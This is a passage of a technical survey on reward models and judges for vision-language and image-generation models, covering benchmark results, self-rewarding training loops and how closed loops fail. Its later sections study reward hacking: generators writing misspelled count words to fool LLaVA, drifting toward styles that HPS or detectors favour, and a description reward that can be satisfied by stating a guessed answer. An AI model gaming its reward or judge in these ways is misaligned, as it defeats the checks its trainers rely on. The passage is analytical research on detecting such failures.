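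R1-Reward has a large lead on Multimodal RewardBench, but its design alone does not explain the lead, because it also had an extra stage of training. The critic's weak result depends partly on its training text. According to Zhang and colleagues, the original version of the critic's design learned from assessments written by people and did slightly better, but such assessments are hard to collect on a large scale.

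They chose the score head for further work because it is simple and quick to run. A head with two layers reached 75.6% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 70.3% for the usual single layer. Heads with three, four and five layers scored 70.8%, 68.6% and 72.7%, an erratic pattern that suggests a lot of chance variation between runs. *You Only Judge Once* also found two layers best, but by only 0.8 points on average over six benchmarks, so the exact number of layers probably matters little.

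Of two common corrections, dividing the score by the logarithm of the answer's length brought no improvement, and adding a penalty that keeps scores near zero lowered accuracy. Averaging the scores from a Qwen and an InternVL reward model gave 82.6% on three multimodal benchmarks, compared with 81.0% for the better model alone. Weighting the models by their accuracy on a validation set did no better than the plain average.

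### What the training data contribute

Zhang and colleagues also trained a separate reward model on each of 11 datasets. The model trained on 378,000 text-only pairs averaged 69.8% on the multimodal benchmarks, while the one trained on RLAIF-V, whose pairs are all about images, averaged 65.1%. Text data are a useful supplement, especially for mathematics. The result also suggests that scores on these benchmarks depend on the ability to judge text, as Zou and colleagues found when they removed the images.

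On VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs, however, most reward models trained on text-only data judged 58% to 63% correctly, while the one trained on RLAIF-V judged 92.4% correctly. Part of that advantage may come from overlap between the training data and the test. Li, Fan and colleagues found that 326 of the benchmark's 1,247 pairs overlap with RLAIF-V. On those pairs, models fine-tuned on RLAIF-V scored 80%, and models not trained on it scored 60% to 64%. On the remaining pairs, the fine-tuned models had no advantage.

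The final BaseReward model trained on 2.8 million pairs from seven of the datasets, including RLAIF-V, and judged 82.2% of all VL-RewardBench pairs correctly. If it gained as much from the overlap, that gain would account for 4 to 5 points of its score.

### The open models for answers about images

The table compares open reward models with three proprietary judges. The first two columns show percentage accuracy on pairs. The third shows results from a newer benchmark of 240 prompts, where the judge must pick the best of four answers and random guessing would score 25%. The BaseReward figures come from Zhang and colleagues, and the others come from *You Only Judge Once*.

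| Model | Design | VL-RewardBench (macro) | Multimodal RewardBench | Best of four answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic | Generative judge | 44.0 | 62.2 | 56.3 |
| InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward | Score head | 70.0 | 66.6 | 55.0 |
| Skywork-VL-Reward | Score head | 69.0 | 74.2 | 52.9 |
| R1-Reward | Generative judge | 71.4 | 82.2 | 58.8 |
| BaseReward | Score head | 80.9 | 72.8 | not tested |
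| Molmo2-4B reward model | Score head, joint scoring | 82.2 | 73.2 | 62.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Proprietary | 70.5 | 82.4 | 71.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Proprietary | 68.6 | 78.2 | 72.9 |
| GPT-5 | Proprietary | 75.0 | 64.6 | 87.1 |

On the two older benchmarks, the best open models match or beat the proprietary ones. On the newer benchmark, all three proprietary judges are well ahead. Self-preference may account for part of that gap, because the newer benchmark's answers come from newer models, including two of the judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Still, an open model's lead on an older benchmark may not carry over to judging the outputs of current models.

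LLaVA-Critic (2024) learned to imitate verdicts and explanations, many of them written by GPT models. InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward and Skywork-VL-Reward followed in 2025. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested these two on VL-RewardBench in *Learning What Matters* and found almost identical macro accuracies of 68.6% and 68.8%. But InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward scored 80.1% on general instructions and 65.3% on hallucinations, while Skywork-VL-Reward scored 65.8% and 79.8%. A developer who wants to reduce hallucinations should therefore compare models by their hallucination scores rather than their averages.

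Chen and colleagues built a score head that shows such differences for each output. Their model, VL-MDR, picks the three most relevant of 21 criteria for a question, such as object counting or privacy, scores the answer on each, and adds up the weighted scores:

reward = Σ weight × σ(criterion score), summed over the three criteria

It reached a macro accuracy of 71.8%, so the breakdown did not reduce accuracy. But the training data contain only pairs on which three open VLMs all agreed with the original label. This filter removed 22% of the pairs, probably including many of the hardest.

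*InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* shows that answer length can distort both a reward model and its evaluation. Its developers removed training pairs in which the preferred answer was much longer than the rejected one. Without this filter, the generator trained on the reward scored higher on open-ended benchmarks, which they attribute to the VLM graders also favouring long answers. With the filter, training raised the generator's score on WildVision, a test of open-ended chat, from 37.5 to 74.6. Its scores on multiple-choice and short-answer benchmarks mostly changed by less than 2 points.

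### Benchmark scores and results in training

R1-Reward scored 9.4 points higher than BaseReward on Multimodal RewardBench but was less useful in training. Zhang and colleagues used each as the reward model for training Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO, with eight answers per prompt. They also tried a rule-based reward that gives 1 for an exact match with the known answer and 0 otherwise, and a hybrid that gives 1 for a match and σ(BaseReward score) otherwise.

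| Reward used in training | Hallucination | Chat (WildVision) | Mathematics (MathVista) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.1 | 48.4 | 61.8 |
| R1-Reward | 44.9 | 51.4 | 61.2 |
| BaseReward | 45.4 | 54.0 | 60.9 |
| Rule only | 46.3 | 46.4 | 63.1 |
| Rule and BaseReward | 47.5 | 54.0 | 64.3 |

The generator trained with BaseReward did better than the one trained with R1-Reward on seven of the paper's nine measures, though often by less than a point. Training with R1-Reward also took much longer, because it had to wait for 56 comparisons per prompt. The hybrid was best or joint best on eight measures, which makes it a sensible default for questions with known answers.

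### Scoring several answers in one pass

An ordinary score head processes the same image again for every answer. *You Only Judge Once* avoids this by putting the prompt, the image and all the answers into one sequence, with a marker between answers. The head reads the model's internal state at the last token of each answer and gives every answer a score. Training raises the share of the best answer:

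loss = −log(e^(best score) / Σ e^(score)), summed over all answers

If the best of four answers scores 2 and the others score 1, 0 and 0, its share is 0.61 and the loss is 0.49. With two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry loss.

With four answers, joint scoring was about twice as fast as separate scoring for images and up to 3.9 times as fast for video. When scoring an answer, the model can see earlier answers but not later ones, so the researchers shuffled the answers during training to prevent position bias.

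Joint scoring can also be more accurate, but the gain depends on the VLM. With the same 73,000 training examples, it raised average accuracy over six benchmarks from 54.0% to 64.8% for Molmo2-4B, but only from 63.0% to 65.1% for Qwen3-VL-4B. With Qwen, separate scoring was more accurate on all three image-pair benchmarks.

The researchers then trained Molmo2-4B as a generator. Its win rate on WildVision rose from 54.6% to 60.2% with joint scoring and to 55.8% with separate scoring. They attribute the larger gain to comparing answers directly, but separate scoring worked unusually badly with Molmo2, so the gap may be smaller for other models.

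### Open models for generated images

UnifiedReward and HPSv3, both from 2025, are the main open reward models for generated images. UnifiedReward is a generative judge for both text answers about images and generated images. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a later version that reasons before its verdict raised macro accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 66.6% to 71.8%, but the benchmark's pairs contain only text answers. HPSv3 is a score-head model that judges only images. It replaces the CLIP encoder of HPSv2 with a VLM and was trained on more than a million human comparisons.

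Training a VLM as a judge can make it less flexible. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on six datasets of single-image judgments covering prompt-following, safety and visual quality. They trained one version to reproduce the correct labels and another to reason first, with a reward for the right verdict. On new images from the six datasets, the two versions performed about equally, with average F1 scores of 79.9 and 79.7.

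They then had to choose between two images on MJ-Bench, a format that neither had trained on:

| Judge | Match with the prompt | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 59.4 | 73.1 |
| Trained to reproduce labels | 55.8 | 49.4 |
| Trained with reinforcement learning | 60.6 | 82.2 |

Training the judge only on labels made it worse than the untrained model. The better version differed in both its reasoning and its training method, so the experiment does not show which helped. Either way, developers should test a trained judge in the format they will use for training.

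### When training a judge also improves its answers

Reinforcement learning on judging can also make a VLM better at answering questions itself. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, took about 40,000 preference pairs from LLaVA-Critic's training data and discarded the explanations that GPT had written. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to find its own reasons and name the better answer. They trained it with GRPO on this reward:

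reward = 0.9 × (1 if the verdict is right) + 0.1 × (1 if the format is right)

Its score on VL-RewardBench rose from 50.7 to 61.5. Its average across benchmarks rose from 54.3 to 57.4, a gain of 3.1 points (the paper's summary gives the relative gain, 5.7%). The evaluation covers 26 benchmarks, but this average leaves out two tests of computer use and includes two tests of judging. Without the judging tests, and with the original model also told to reason before answering, the gain is about 2.7 points.

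Scores rose from 22.1 to 30.6 on MathVision, a test of mathematics with images, but only from 80.7 to 80.9 on MMBench, a general test.

Training a model to answer questions does not seem to improve its judging in the same way. ThinkLite-VL-7B, which started from the same model and learned from questions with known answers, averaged 56.8 overall but scored 47.3 on VL-RewardBench, lower than before training. A plausible explanation is that a model often has to solve a problem to choose between two answers, but can solve it without having to spot someone else's error.

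### Training a judge without human labels

If developers make the worse answer themselves, they know which answer should win and need nobody to label the pair. Lin, Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-11B this way, using only its own outputs:

1. For captions and long answers, the model writes a response and then a copy with deliberate errors, such as a changed colour or number.
2. For questions with short answers, it answers 16 times. The most common answer counts as the better one if at least five responses agree, and a different answer, chosen at random, counts as the worse one.
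3. The model judges each pair in both orders and explains its verdicts.
4. The researchers keep the explanations only if the model picked the intended winner in both orders, and fine-tune the model on them.
5. The improved judge repeats steps 3 and 4.

Over four rounds, the judge's macro accuracy on VL-RewardBench rose from 38.3% to 53.8%, according to the results table (the abstract gives 51%). The gain is large, but the judge started well below the 50% expected from guessing and finished only slightly above it. Its accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench rose from 49.9% to 53.9% but barely changed on safety, for which the researchers had made no examples.

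Using the most common answer worked better than using the known correct one, partly because it left more examples to train on. Lin, Hu and colleagues also suspect that a judge can pick a correct answer for a bad reason, such as its style, and then learn from that reason.

The method keeps few training pairs for the kinds of visual error that the judge regularly overlooks, because the judge will rarely pick the intended winner in both orders. But the share of judgments kept rose from 19% to 43% over the rounds, so the judge learned to handle some pairs that it had failed at first.

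Li, Fan and colleagues (October 2026) leave the VLM unchanged and train only a linear head:

score = w · h

Here h is the average of the model's internal states over the words of the answer. Training adjusts only the weights w, which are 2,048 numbers for Qwen3-VL-2B. The head learns to score web captions above altered copies, such as "two brown horses beside a red fence" above "two brown horses beside a blue fence". A program can produce 22,000 such pairs in 10 seconds.

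Keeping the rest of the caption the same was important. When the researchers instead paired human captions with model-written ones, the head learned to recognise human authors. It scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, and the captions it chose had more invented objects than randomly chosen ones. Having the head read six layers below the top instead of at the top raised the 4B model's accuracy by 5.8 points.

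With the 32B model, the head judged 72.4% of VL-RewardBench pairs correctly, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o, and needed about a thousandth of the computation of full fine-tuning. On Multimodal RewardBench 2, however, the head scored 59.9%, while the same VLM scored 64.6% when asked to judge directly.

### Benchmark rank and the best of N outputs

A reward model is useful if it can pick the best of several outputs from one generator. Li, Fan and colleagues tested this with 500 hard questions about photographs. Qwen3-VL-2B and Qwen3-VL-8B each answered every question 16 times, and each method in the table picked one answer. The last two columns show the percentage of chosen answers that were correct.

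| Method of choosing | VL-RewardBench | Answers from the 2B model | Answers from the 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head on the 2B model | 66.9 | 74.2 | 77.6 |
| Linear head on the 8B model | 68.2 | 76.2 | 74.0 |
| Likelihood of the answer, no training | 56.9 | 71.4 | 76.0 |
| Most common answer | – | 73.6 | 66.8 |
| Random choice | – | 67.2 | 64.8 |

The 8B head ranks higher on the benchmark but was worse at choosing among the 8B model's answers. An untrained judge that picks the most probable answer did nearly as well as the best head at this task, although it is about 10 points behind on the benchmark. The generator mattered more. The 8B model often repeated the same wrong answer, so taking its most common answer barely helped, and any other method did much better. For the 2B model's answers, the differences between using the heads, picking the most probable answer and taking the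 most common one are within the margin of error.

The contrast is stronger for captions. Choosing captions with the 8B head did not reduce invented objects. Of the chosen captions, 39.7% contained one, compared with 37.1% when the generator wrote a single caption as usual. The researchers then trained a head on 3,462 pairs of the generators' own outputs, which automatic checks had marked as right or wrong. This head scored only 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, but choosing with it lowered the share of captions with invented objects to 32.1%. The same kind of check supplied the training labels and the final measurement, so the captions may have improved less in other respects.

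These results seem to conflict with the high correlations that Hu and colleagues found between benchmark scores and success at picking the best of eight outputs. An earlier study of VL-RewardBench, which Li, Fan and colleagues cite, also found a correlation above 0.9 for judges that write their verdicts. The most likely explanation is that those studies compared judges ranging from weak to strong, whereas most of the heads here are only a few points apart. A benchmark can separate good judges from bad ones without reliably ranking the good ones. The heads also learned from different kinds of pairs, which may affect their choices more than it affects their benchmark scores.

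A developer can therefore use benchmarks to shortlist reward models, then choose among them by testing them on the generator's own outputs. A few hundred prompts with 16 outputs each are enough to reveal large differences. People or an automatic checker label the good outputs, and each reward model picks one output per prompt. Its picks should clearly beat random picks and, for questions with short answers, the most common answer.

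## Letting a model reward itself

A VLM can score its own answers, and a unified multimodal model such as BAGEL can use its image-reading branch to score its own pictures, so a developer doesn't always need a separate judge. This is plausible because a model can often recognise an error that it still makes. For example, a model can check a picture of three red cups to the left of a blue plate just by answering a few questions about it, but to draw the picture it must get the number, colours and positions right all at once.

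A unified model's skill at generating images can vary widely with little change in its skill at understanding them. In *Learning to Generate via Understanding*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of a unified model called X-Omni. The first scored slightly higher than the second on MMT-Bench, a test of image understanding (50.7 against 49.8), but much lower on GenEval, a test of image generation (21 out of 100 against 68).

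### Text answers: Calibrated Self-Rewarding and Vision-SR1

*Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models* (2024) was an early attempt with text answers. The model writes several candidate answers and scores them itself, step by step, under a visual constraint that ties the score to the image. It then trains on the resulting preferences with DPO and repeats the cycle. Without the visual constraint, the model would probably favour the wording it is most likely to generate.

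Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-SR1*, reward the model's description of the image separately from its answer:

1. The model sees the image and the question. It writes a description of what it sees, then its reasoning and an answer.
2. The same model receives only the question and the description, and answers again.
3. If the second answer is correct, the description earns a reward.

The two rewards are:

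answer reward = (1 if the first answer is correct) + α × format reward

visual reward = (1 if the second answer is correct) + α × format reward

The format reward is for following the required layout, and its weight is α, which is between 0 and 1. If the question is how many red cars are on a street, the description "several cars are parked outside a shop" will usually earn no visual reward, while "two red cars and a white van" will earn one. GRPO calculates a separate advantage for each reward and weights the two equally. If it added the rewards instead, a lucky guess after a poor description would earn as much as a wrong answer after a good one.

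Both rewards depend on known correct answers, so the model's judgment alone does not determine what counts as true. Li and colleagues trained three models on 47,000 such questions, with and without the visual reward. The table shows their average scores on seven benchmarks.

| Base model | Before training | Answer reward only | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35.5 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
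| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.5 | 50.7 | 52.2 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 44.4 | 46.0 | 49.5 |

Most of the gain for the Qwen models came from ordinary training on correct answers, and the visual reward added 1.5 to 1.7 points. It added 3.5 points for MiMo, almost half of which came from a single test of estimating numbers. The extra pass lengthened a short training run of the 7B model from 10.5 to 13 hours. The visual reward may also help preserve reasoning without images. The 7B model's score on MATH-500, a text-only mathematics test, fell from 73.4 to 68.2 with the answer reward alone but only to 70.8 with both rewards.

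It is less clear that the visual reward makes models look harder at the image. Li and colleagues measured how often a model gave a correct answer after a description from which Gemini 2.5 Flash could not work out that answer. Averaged over the seven benchmarks, this happened in 8.4% of cases for the 3B model with the visual reward and 9.1% without it. For the 7B model, the rate was 8.7% either way. (The averages printed in the paper are higher and do not match its figures for the individual benchmarks.)

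The model can also earn the visual reward without using the image. It is given the question before it writes the description, so it can put its answer there. "The sign shows a speed limit of 50" earns the reward whenever 50 is correct, even if the model guessed it. The test with Gemini would not detect this either, because Gemini is given the same description. Detecting it would require someone to compare the descriptions with the images.

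### SRUM: scores for the whole image and its regions

In unified multimodal models, the understanding branch can score the images that the generation branch produces. In *SRUM* (Jin, Niu et al., 2025), BAGEL generated images for the training prompts of T2I-CompBench, which tests combinations of objects, attributes and positions. A separate segmentation model proposed regions in each image. BAGEL's understanding branch then identified the object in each region and scored it from −1 to 1 for relevance and visual quality. It also scored the whole image for composition, and the researchers rescaled that score to between 0 and 1.

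SRUM saves these scores and then trains the generation branch to reproduce its own images, with a different weight for each region. Combining the two terms of the training loss gives:

weight of a region = global score × regional score + 0.5

For the prompt "a microwave hidden by a horse", one image received a global score of 1, with region scores of 0.95 for the horse and 0 for the floor. At that global score, a region's weight is its own score plus 0.5, which gives 1.45 for the horse and 0.5 for the floor. A region that scored −0.8 would have a weight of −0.3, and training would push the generator away from it. Even with a perfect global score, only regions that score below −0.5 get negative weights. The constant 0.5 keeps the generator close to its earlier images.

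Training raised BAGEL's score on T2I-CompBench from 82.2 to 86.6 without reasoning, and from 84.5 to 88.4 when it reasoned before drawing. The paper's headline gain, from 82.18 to 88.37, compares the original model without reasoning to the trained model with reasoning. BLIP3o, another unified model, improved only from 84.7 to 85.8.

Qwen2.5-VL models graded these images, and gains were smaller on other measures. Older automatic metrics on the same benchmark rose by 1.3 to 3.3 points for BAGEL without reasoning. On GenEval, which uses an object detector, the average of the six categories rose only from 84.7 to 85.3. Some of the improvement also comes from the extra training itself rather than from the scores. On T2I-ReasonBench, where prompts require some reasoning, BAGEL scored 43.8 at first, 45.4 after training on its own images without scores, and 46.8 with SRUM. Leaving out the regional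 scores lowered the T2I-CompBench result by about 1 point.

Using the larger Qwen2.5-VL-32B as the judge instead of BAGEL gave 88.0 on T2I-CompBench, slightly below the 88.4 from self-scoring. BAGEL's own branch also slightly outperformed a larger outside judge when Huang and colleagues used prompt likelihood as the reward.

### SUDER and GvU: likelihood as a self-reward

SUDER trains both branches. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multimodal Understanding and Generation with Dual Self-rewards*, score each output by how well the model can recover the input from it:

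reward for an image = mean log-probability of the prompt's tokens, given the image

reward for a description = mean log-probability of the image's tokens, given the description

SUDER scores generated images by the prompt likelihood described earlier. It scores a description of an image by how likely the image is given that description, which requires a model that generates images as a sequence of tokens, such as Janus-Pro-7B. Because all descriptions of an image are scored by the likelihood of that same image, common phrasing has no direct advantage.

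The model produces eight outputs for each input and trains on the best and worst with SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no frozen copy of the model. The training data are 5,600 prompts and 5,600 unrelated, uncaptioned images. Janus-Pro-7B's score rose from 79 to 84 on GenEval and from 74.0 to 81.5 on LLaVA-Bench, a test of open-ended answers about images. Its scores on four other tests of understanding changed by at most half a point.

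Improving one branch can harm the other. When Hong and colleagues trained a model only on the understanding branch's task, its score for drawing the right colours fell from 64.3 to 53.1. Training on both tasks raised the score to 77.7.

A later attempt to repeat the result on a smaller model failed. Zhou, Gan and Wang (2026) reimplemented SUDER on Janus-Pro-1B in *Mutually Adversarial Self-Training with Evolving Data for Unified Multimodal Models*. The GenEval score barely changed, from 74.4 to 74.3, and the average understanding score fell from 56.9 to 56.3. They also had the model describe an image, redraw it from the description and repeat this eight times. The final images were less similar to the originals after SUDER training (0.745, where 1 means identical features) than before (0.779). This was one run with a smaller model and different data, so it doesn't refute the original result,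 but the gains may not carry over to other models.

GvU, the method that Pan and colleagues propose, trains only the generator. Its reward is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the prompt's L tokens, given the image:

reward = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L)^(1/L)

For the earlier prompt "two cats", the reward is 0.63 for the picture of two cats and 0.20 for the picture of five. Pan and colleagues call the reward token-level because it uses the probability of every token, but each image receives a single score. The reward ranks the images for a prompt exactly as SUDER's image reward does, because one is the exponential of the other, but the distances between scores differ.

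Using GRPO, GvU raised the GenEval score of the stronger X-Omni version from 68 to 81 and that of the weaker version from 21 to about 50. This supports the idea that self-reward helps most when a model understands images much better than it generates them, although a weak generator also has more room to improve. Understanding changed little. The stronger version's MMT-Bench score rose from 49.8 to 49.9, and its scores on five of six other tests fell slightly.

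### When the inputs become too easy

As a model improves, more of its outputs for a given input receive nearly the same reward, so group-relative advantages carry little information. Two methods from 2026 make the model find harder inputs.

Zhou, Gan and Wang call theirs MATE. In one direction, it works as follows:

1. The understanding branch writes four descriptions of an image.
2. UnifiedReward, an open reward model, filters out descriptions that do not fit the image.
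3. The generator draws eight images from each remaining description. UnifiedReward scores how well they match the description, and a small bonus rewards similarity to the original image.
4. The description with the lowest average score becomes the challenge, and GRPO trains the generator on its eight images.
5. In the next round, that description is the starting point for the opposite task. The generator draws four images from it, and the understanding branch trains on the one it describes worst.

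The filter is important because the description that is hardest to draw may be wrong. Without the filter, MATE's average score on two image-generation benchmarks fell from 80.3 to 79.3.

Janus-Pro-1B's average score started at 78.3. It rose to 79.9 when every round used the original inputs, and to 79.5 when every round also used the easiest candidates. More than half of the 2-point gain therefore did not depend on hard or changing inputs. Zhou and colleagues ran each version once and call these differences suggestive. The average understanding score rose from 56.9 to 57.6 and was just as high without the harder inputs.

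In *Ask, Solve, Generate*, Thawkar, Venkatraman and colleagues (2026) instead use a question-asking loop. They freeze the unified model's original weights and add small sets of trainable weights for three roles: a proposer that asks questions about unlabelled images, a solver that answers them, and a generator that produces images. The solver answers each question under seven differently worded instructions and receives a reward for agreeing with its most common answer. The proposer receives a larger reward for questions on which those answers partly disagree.

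This signal disappears when all seven answers agree, even if the solver is unsure. Suppose it gives "three" a probability of 0.55 and "four" 0.45. It may write "three" every time. The method therefore also measures the entropy of the solver's token probabilities:

H = −Σ p log p

The entropy of a token prediction is 0.69 nats if two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, but only 0.06 if the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01. The proposer's reward depends on how the highest entropy among the first five answer tokens ranks against the values for the last 128 questions. Because the ranking is relative, some questions still count as hard after the solver has improved.

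To train the generator, the solver captions a real image and the generator draws a new one from the caption. The solver then answers the same questions about both images, and most of the reward comes from matching answers. The table shows results for three base models. MMMU is a test of college-level questions with images.

| Base model | GenEval before | GenEval after | MMMU before | MMMU after |
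|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP3o-8B | 84 | 87 | 50.6 | 52.8 |
| BAGEL | 82 | 85 | 55.3 | 58.8 |
| VARGPT-v1.1 | 53 | 56 | 48.6 | 51.6 |

Without the entropy measure, BLIP3o reached only 51.0 on MMMU, so the measure accounts for most of the gain in understanding. Training on the model's own images instead of real ones also gave smaller gains, with 52.0 on MMMU and 85 on GenEval.

### How closed loops can fail

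Most of these methods also rely on something outside the model being trained. Vision-SR1 uses known answers, SRUM uses a segmentation model, MATE uses an outside reward model, and *Ask, Solve, Generate* uses frozen measures of similarity. SUDER and GvU rely on the model alone for their rewards, so an outside check matters most for them.

One danger is that both branches share an error. If the generator draws six-fingered hands and the understanding branch does not flag them, the reward will not correct the generator. This concern is mainly theoretical, because these experiments do not measure how often it happens, but individual cases exist. Jin and colleagues assigned apple to 1, banana to 2 and watermelon to 3, and asked for a picture of the fruit that matches 1 + 3 − 2 + 1. The model failed to work out the answer, watermelon, and drew an apple. A branch that makes the same mistake cannot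 correct the picture. Judges trained on their own synthetic data have a similar limit. A detector or a judge from another model family can catch many shared errors, but judges from different families also miss some of the same errors, so people should check some of the images too.

A loop can also reward confident wrong answers. Suppose a picture shows three boats, and the solver answers "four" five times and "three" twice. Rewarding the most common answer makes "four" more likely, so agreement rises while accuracy falls. This effect is certain for such a question, but its overall size is unknown. In the experiments by Thawkar and colleagues, average accuracy rose, so the correct majorities seem to have outweighed the wrong ones. However, when they trained all of BLIP3o's weights instead of the small added sets, its scores fell below the starting point, to 50.2 on MMMU and 83 on GenEval.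 The model may have learned to satisfy the reward without improving, or the training may have been unstable. To catch this, a developer can set aside a few hundred questions with known answers and track both agreement and accuracy on them. If agreement keeps rising after accuracy has stopped, the developer should stop training.

The third danger is that the outputs become too similar. Prompt likelihood favours the image from which the prompt is easiest to guess, often the most typical one, such as a dog in profile on a plain background. Again, this is inferred rather than measured for self-rewarding models, although Liu and colleagues saw such a collapse when they trained an image generator on PickScore without a KL penalty. Thawkar and colleagues include a small bonus for variety, but their main ablations do not isolate its effect. A developer can check for the problem by generating 20 images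 per prompt from a fixed set of prompts, before and during training, and measuring their similarity with an image encoder that was not used in the reward. People should also compare the images side by side, since an encoder may miss a shared style.

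## How image generators learn to exploit the judge

In a self-rewarding loop, errors survive because the generator and the judge share them. With a separate judge, the generator can also find errors that only the judge makes. Reinforcement learning is good at finding these errors because it tries many outputs and reinforces those that score well. An example appeared in 2023, in one of the first experiments to train an image generator on a VLM's feedback.

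### LLaVA's descriptions as a reward

Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on prompts that combined 45 common animals with three activities: riding a bike, playing chess and washing dishes. They asked LLaVA what was happening in each picture and compared its answer with the prompt using BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning. They chose the recall version, which looks in the description for the closest match to each word of the prompt:

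reward = similarity of each prompt word to its closest match in the description, averaged over the prompt

If the prompt is "a dolphin riding a bike" and LLaVA describes a dolphin swimming in the sea, "dolphin" has a close match in the description but "bike" does not. The rest of the description has little effect on recall, so unrequested objects or an odd style barely lower the score.

With training, the pictures matched their prompts much better. Black and colleagues show this mainly with the images themselves, because a small change in BERTScore can reflect a large difference in meaning. The original model had never successfully drawn a dolphin riding a bike, so that prompt alone would have given it nothing to learn from. The model improved on such prompts only because it was also learning from easier ones. The improvement extended to animals outside the training set and to a new activity,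 taking an exam.

Nearly all the pictures also became more cartoon-like or artistic, though neither the prompts nor the reward specified such a style. Black and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Animals doing household chores appear more often in cartoons than in photographs in Stable Diffusion's pretraining data, so the style may have come with the content. Or the generator may have adapted to its judge, because LLaVA may recognise simple cartoons more easily. They did not test either explanation. Comparing LLaVA's rewards for photographs and cartoons of the same scenes would help to decide between them. In either case, the reward did nothing to stop the drift, because recall would have changed little even if LLaVA had called a picture a cartoon.

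### Writing the number instead of drawing it

The appendix on over-optimisation describes a clearer exploit. When prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write text resembling the number in the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One image shows eight turtles below the words "sixx ttutttas". LLaVA treated the writing as evidence of the count.

Stable Diffusion 1.4 could hardly spell, but text that roughly resembled "six turtles" was apparently enough to raise the reward, so training reinforced it. Training alone had produced much the same trick that Hwang and colleagues later used deliberately on judges.

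Black and colleagues trained without a KL penalty. For each method, they looked for the last version of the generator saved before its pictures began to deteriorate and took their examples from it. The published pictures therefore show each generator near its best, and longer training would have made it worse. In another test, with ImageReward as the reward, a separate aesthetic score began to fall within 25,000 scored images for one of four prompts, "four wolves in the park", which also involved counting.

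### Why CLIP-based rewards are easy to exploit

Black and colleagues call the turtle trick a typographic attack. The term comes from research on CLIP, which can mistake an object for something else if someone attaches a label with the wrong word. LLaVA reads images through CLIP's image encoder, so it may have inherited this weakness. CLIP probably acquired it because captions on the internet often repeat words visible in the picture, such as the title on a book cover, so reading those words helped it match images with captions.

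CLIP is also poor at judging relations and counts, which its training seldom required, and it did worse than random guessing on Winoground. If a reward barely distinguishes a cup on a plate from a plate on a cup, a generator cannot learn the difference from it. The generator can probably raise its score more easily by making the cup and plate more conspicuous.

The same weakness can affect generators that write text. *Multimodal Knowledge Alignment with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes training GPT-2, an early language model, to write texts that CLIP places close to an image. The paper warns that incoherent text could earn a high reward, since CLIP does not require fluent sentences. The researchers added a second reward for text to which a language model assigns high probability.

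Reward models built on CLIP also learn to favour certain styles. The LAION aesthetics predictor adds a linear layer to CLIP and was trained on 176,000 human ratings, in which the top-rated images were mostly artworks. When Black and colleagues used it as a reward, their generator switched from naturalistic pictures to artistic drawings. PickScore and the Human Preference Score (HPS), also built on CLIP, learn to reward features that tend to accompany preferred images, including colours and style, even if people preferred the images for other reasons.

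Optimising for such a preference can make images worse in other ways. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) reports that training on PickScore tends to reduce image quality, and that rewarding legible text slightly harms aesthetics. In Liu and colleagues' PickScore run, however, automatic quality scores held steady, so the damage evidently depends on the training method and on what researchers measure.

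### Training Janus-Pro on different rewards

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, from January 2026, compares several rewards on the same generator, the unified model Janus-Pro. Each run made three passes through the same prompts, or about 3,000 steps. Three runs used a single reward, either HPS, the object detector Grounding DINO, or ORM, a VLM fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. A fourth combined HPS with Grounding DINO. Throughout training, the researchers also scored the images with measures that were not part of the reward.

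| Reward | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | Typical images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, aesthetic score | Object detection, match with the prompt | Vivid, over-saturated colours |
| Grounding DINO | Object detection | HPS, aesthetic score, image quality | Bare scenes centred on an object |
| ORM | Match with the prompt | HPS, aesthetic score, image quality | Bare scenes centred on an object |
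| HPS and Grounding DINO | Moderate, steadier gains | No clear pattern reported | Still over-saturated |

The scenes may be bare because a detailed background can only lower the reward. A detector recognises a cow most reliably when the cow is large, central and unobstructed. HPS has the opposite fault, since bright colours raise the score even when an object is missing.

PickScore did not rise steadily in any of the runs, even when the generator was trained with HPS as the reward. Both scorers were trained on human preferences, so images that people liked more should have raised both scores. The generator seems to have learned what HPS in particular rewards. Two VLM-based scores, VQAScore and UnifiedReward, did not rise steadily either.

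The published curves for the HPS run stop at 1,200 steps because the scores began to collapse shortly afterwards. The paper does not explain the collapse. If the HPS score fell along with the others, training had probably become unstable, since a generator that was exploiting HPS would have kept that score high.

### A weak generator can still gain from a flawed reward

The researchers also had GPT-4o grade the trained generators on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require some knowledge of the world. The table shows GPT-4o's grades, from 0 to 1, for consistency with the prompt and for realism, for the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro.

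| Reward used in training | Consistency, 1B | Realism, 1B | Consistency, 7B | Realism, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.434 | 0.547 |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.416 | 0.475 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.445 | 0.517 |
| ORM | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.442 | 0.580 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.478 | 0.570 |

Every reward improved the small model on both measures, which complicates the paper's account of narrow optimisation. In the larger model, HPS lowered both measures and Grounding DINO lowered realism. Apparently a weak generator has so much to learn that even a crude reward helps, but such a reward is more likely to make a better generator worse.

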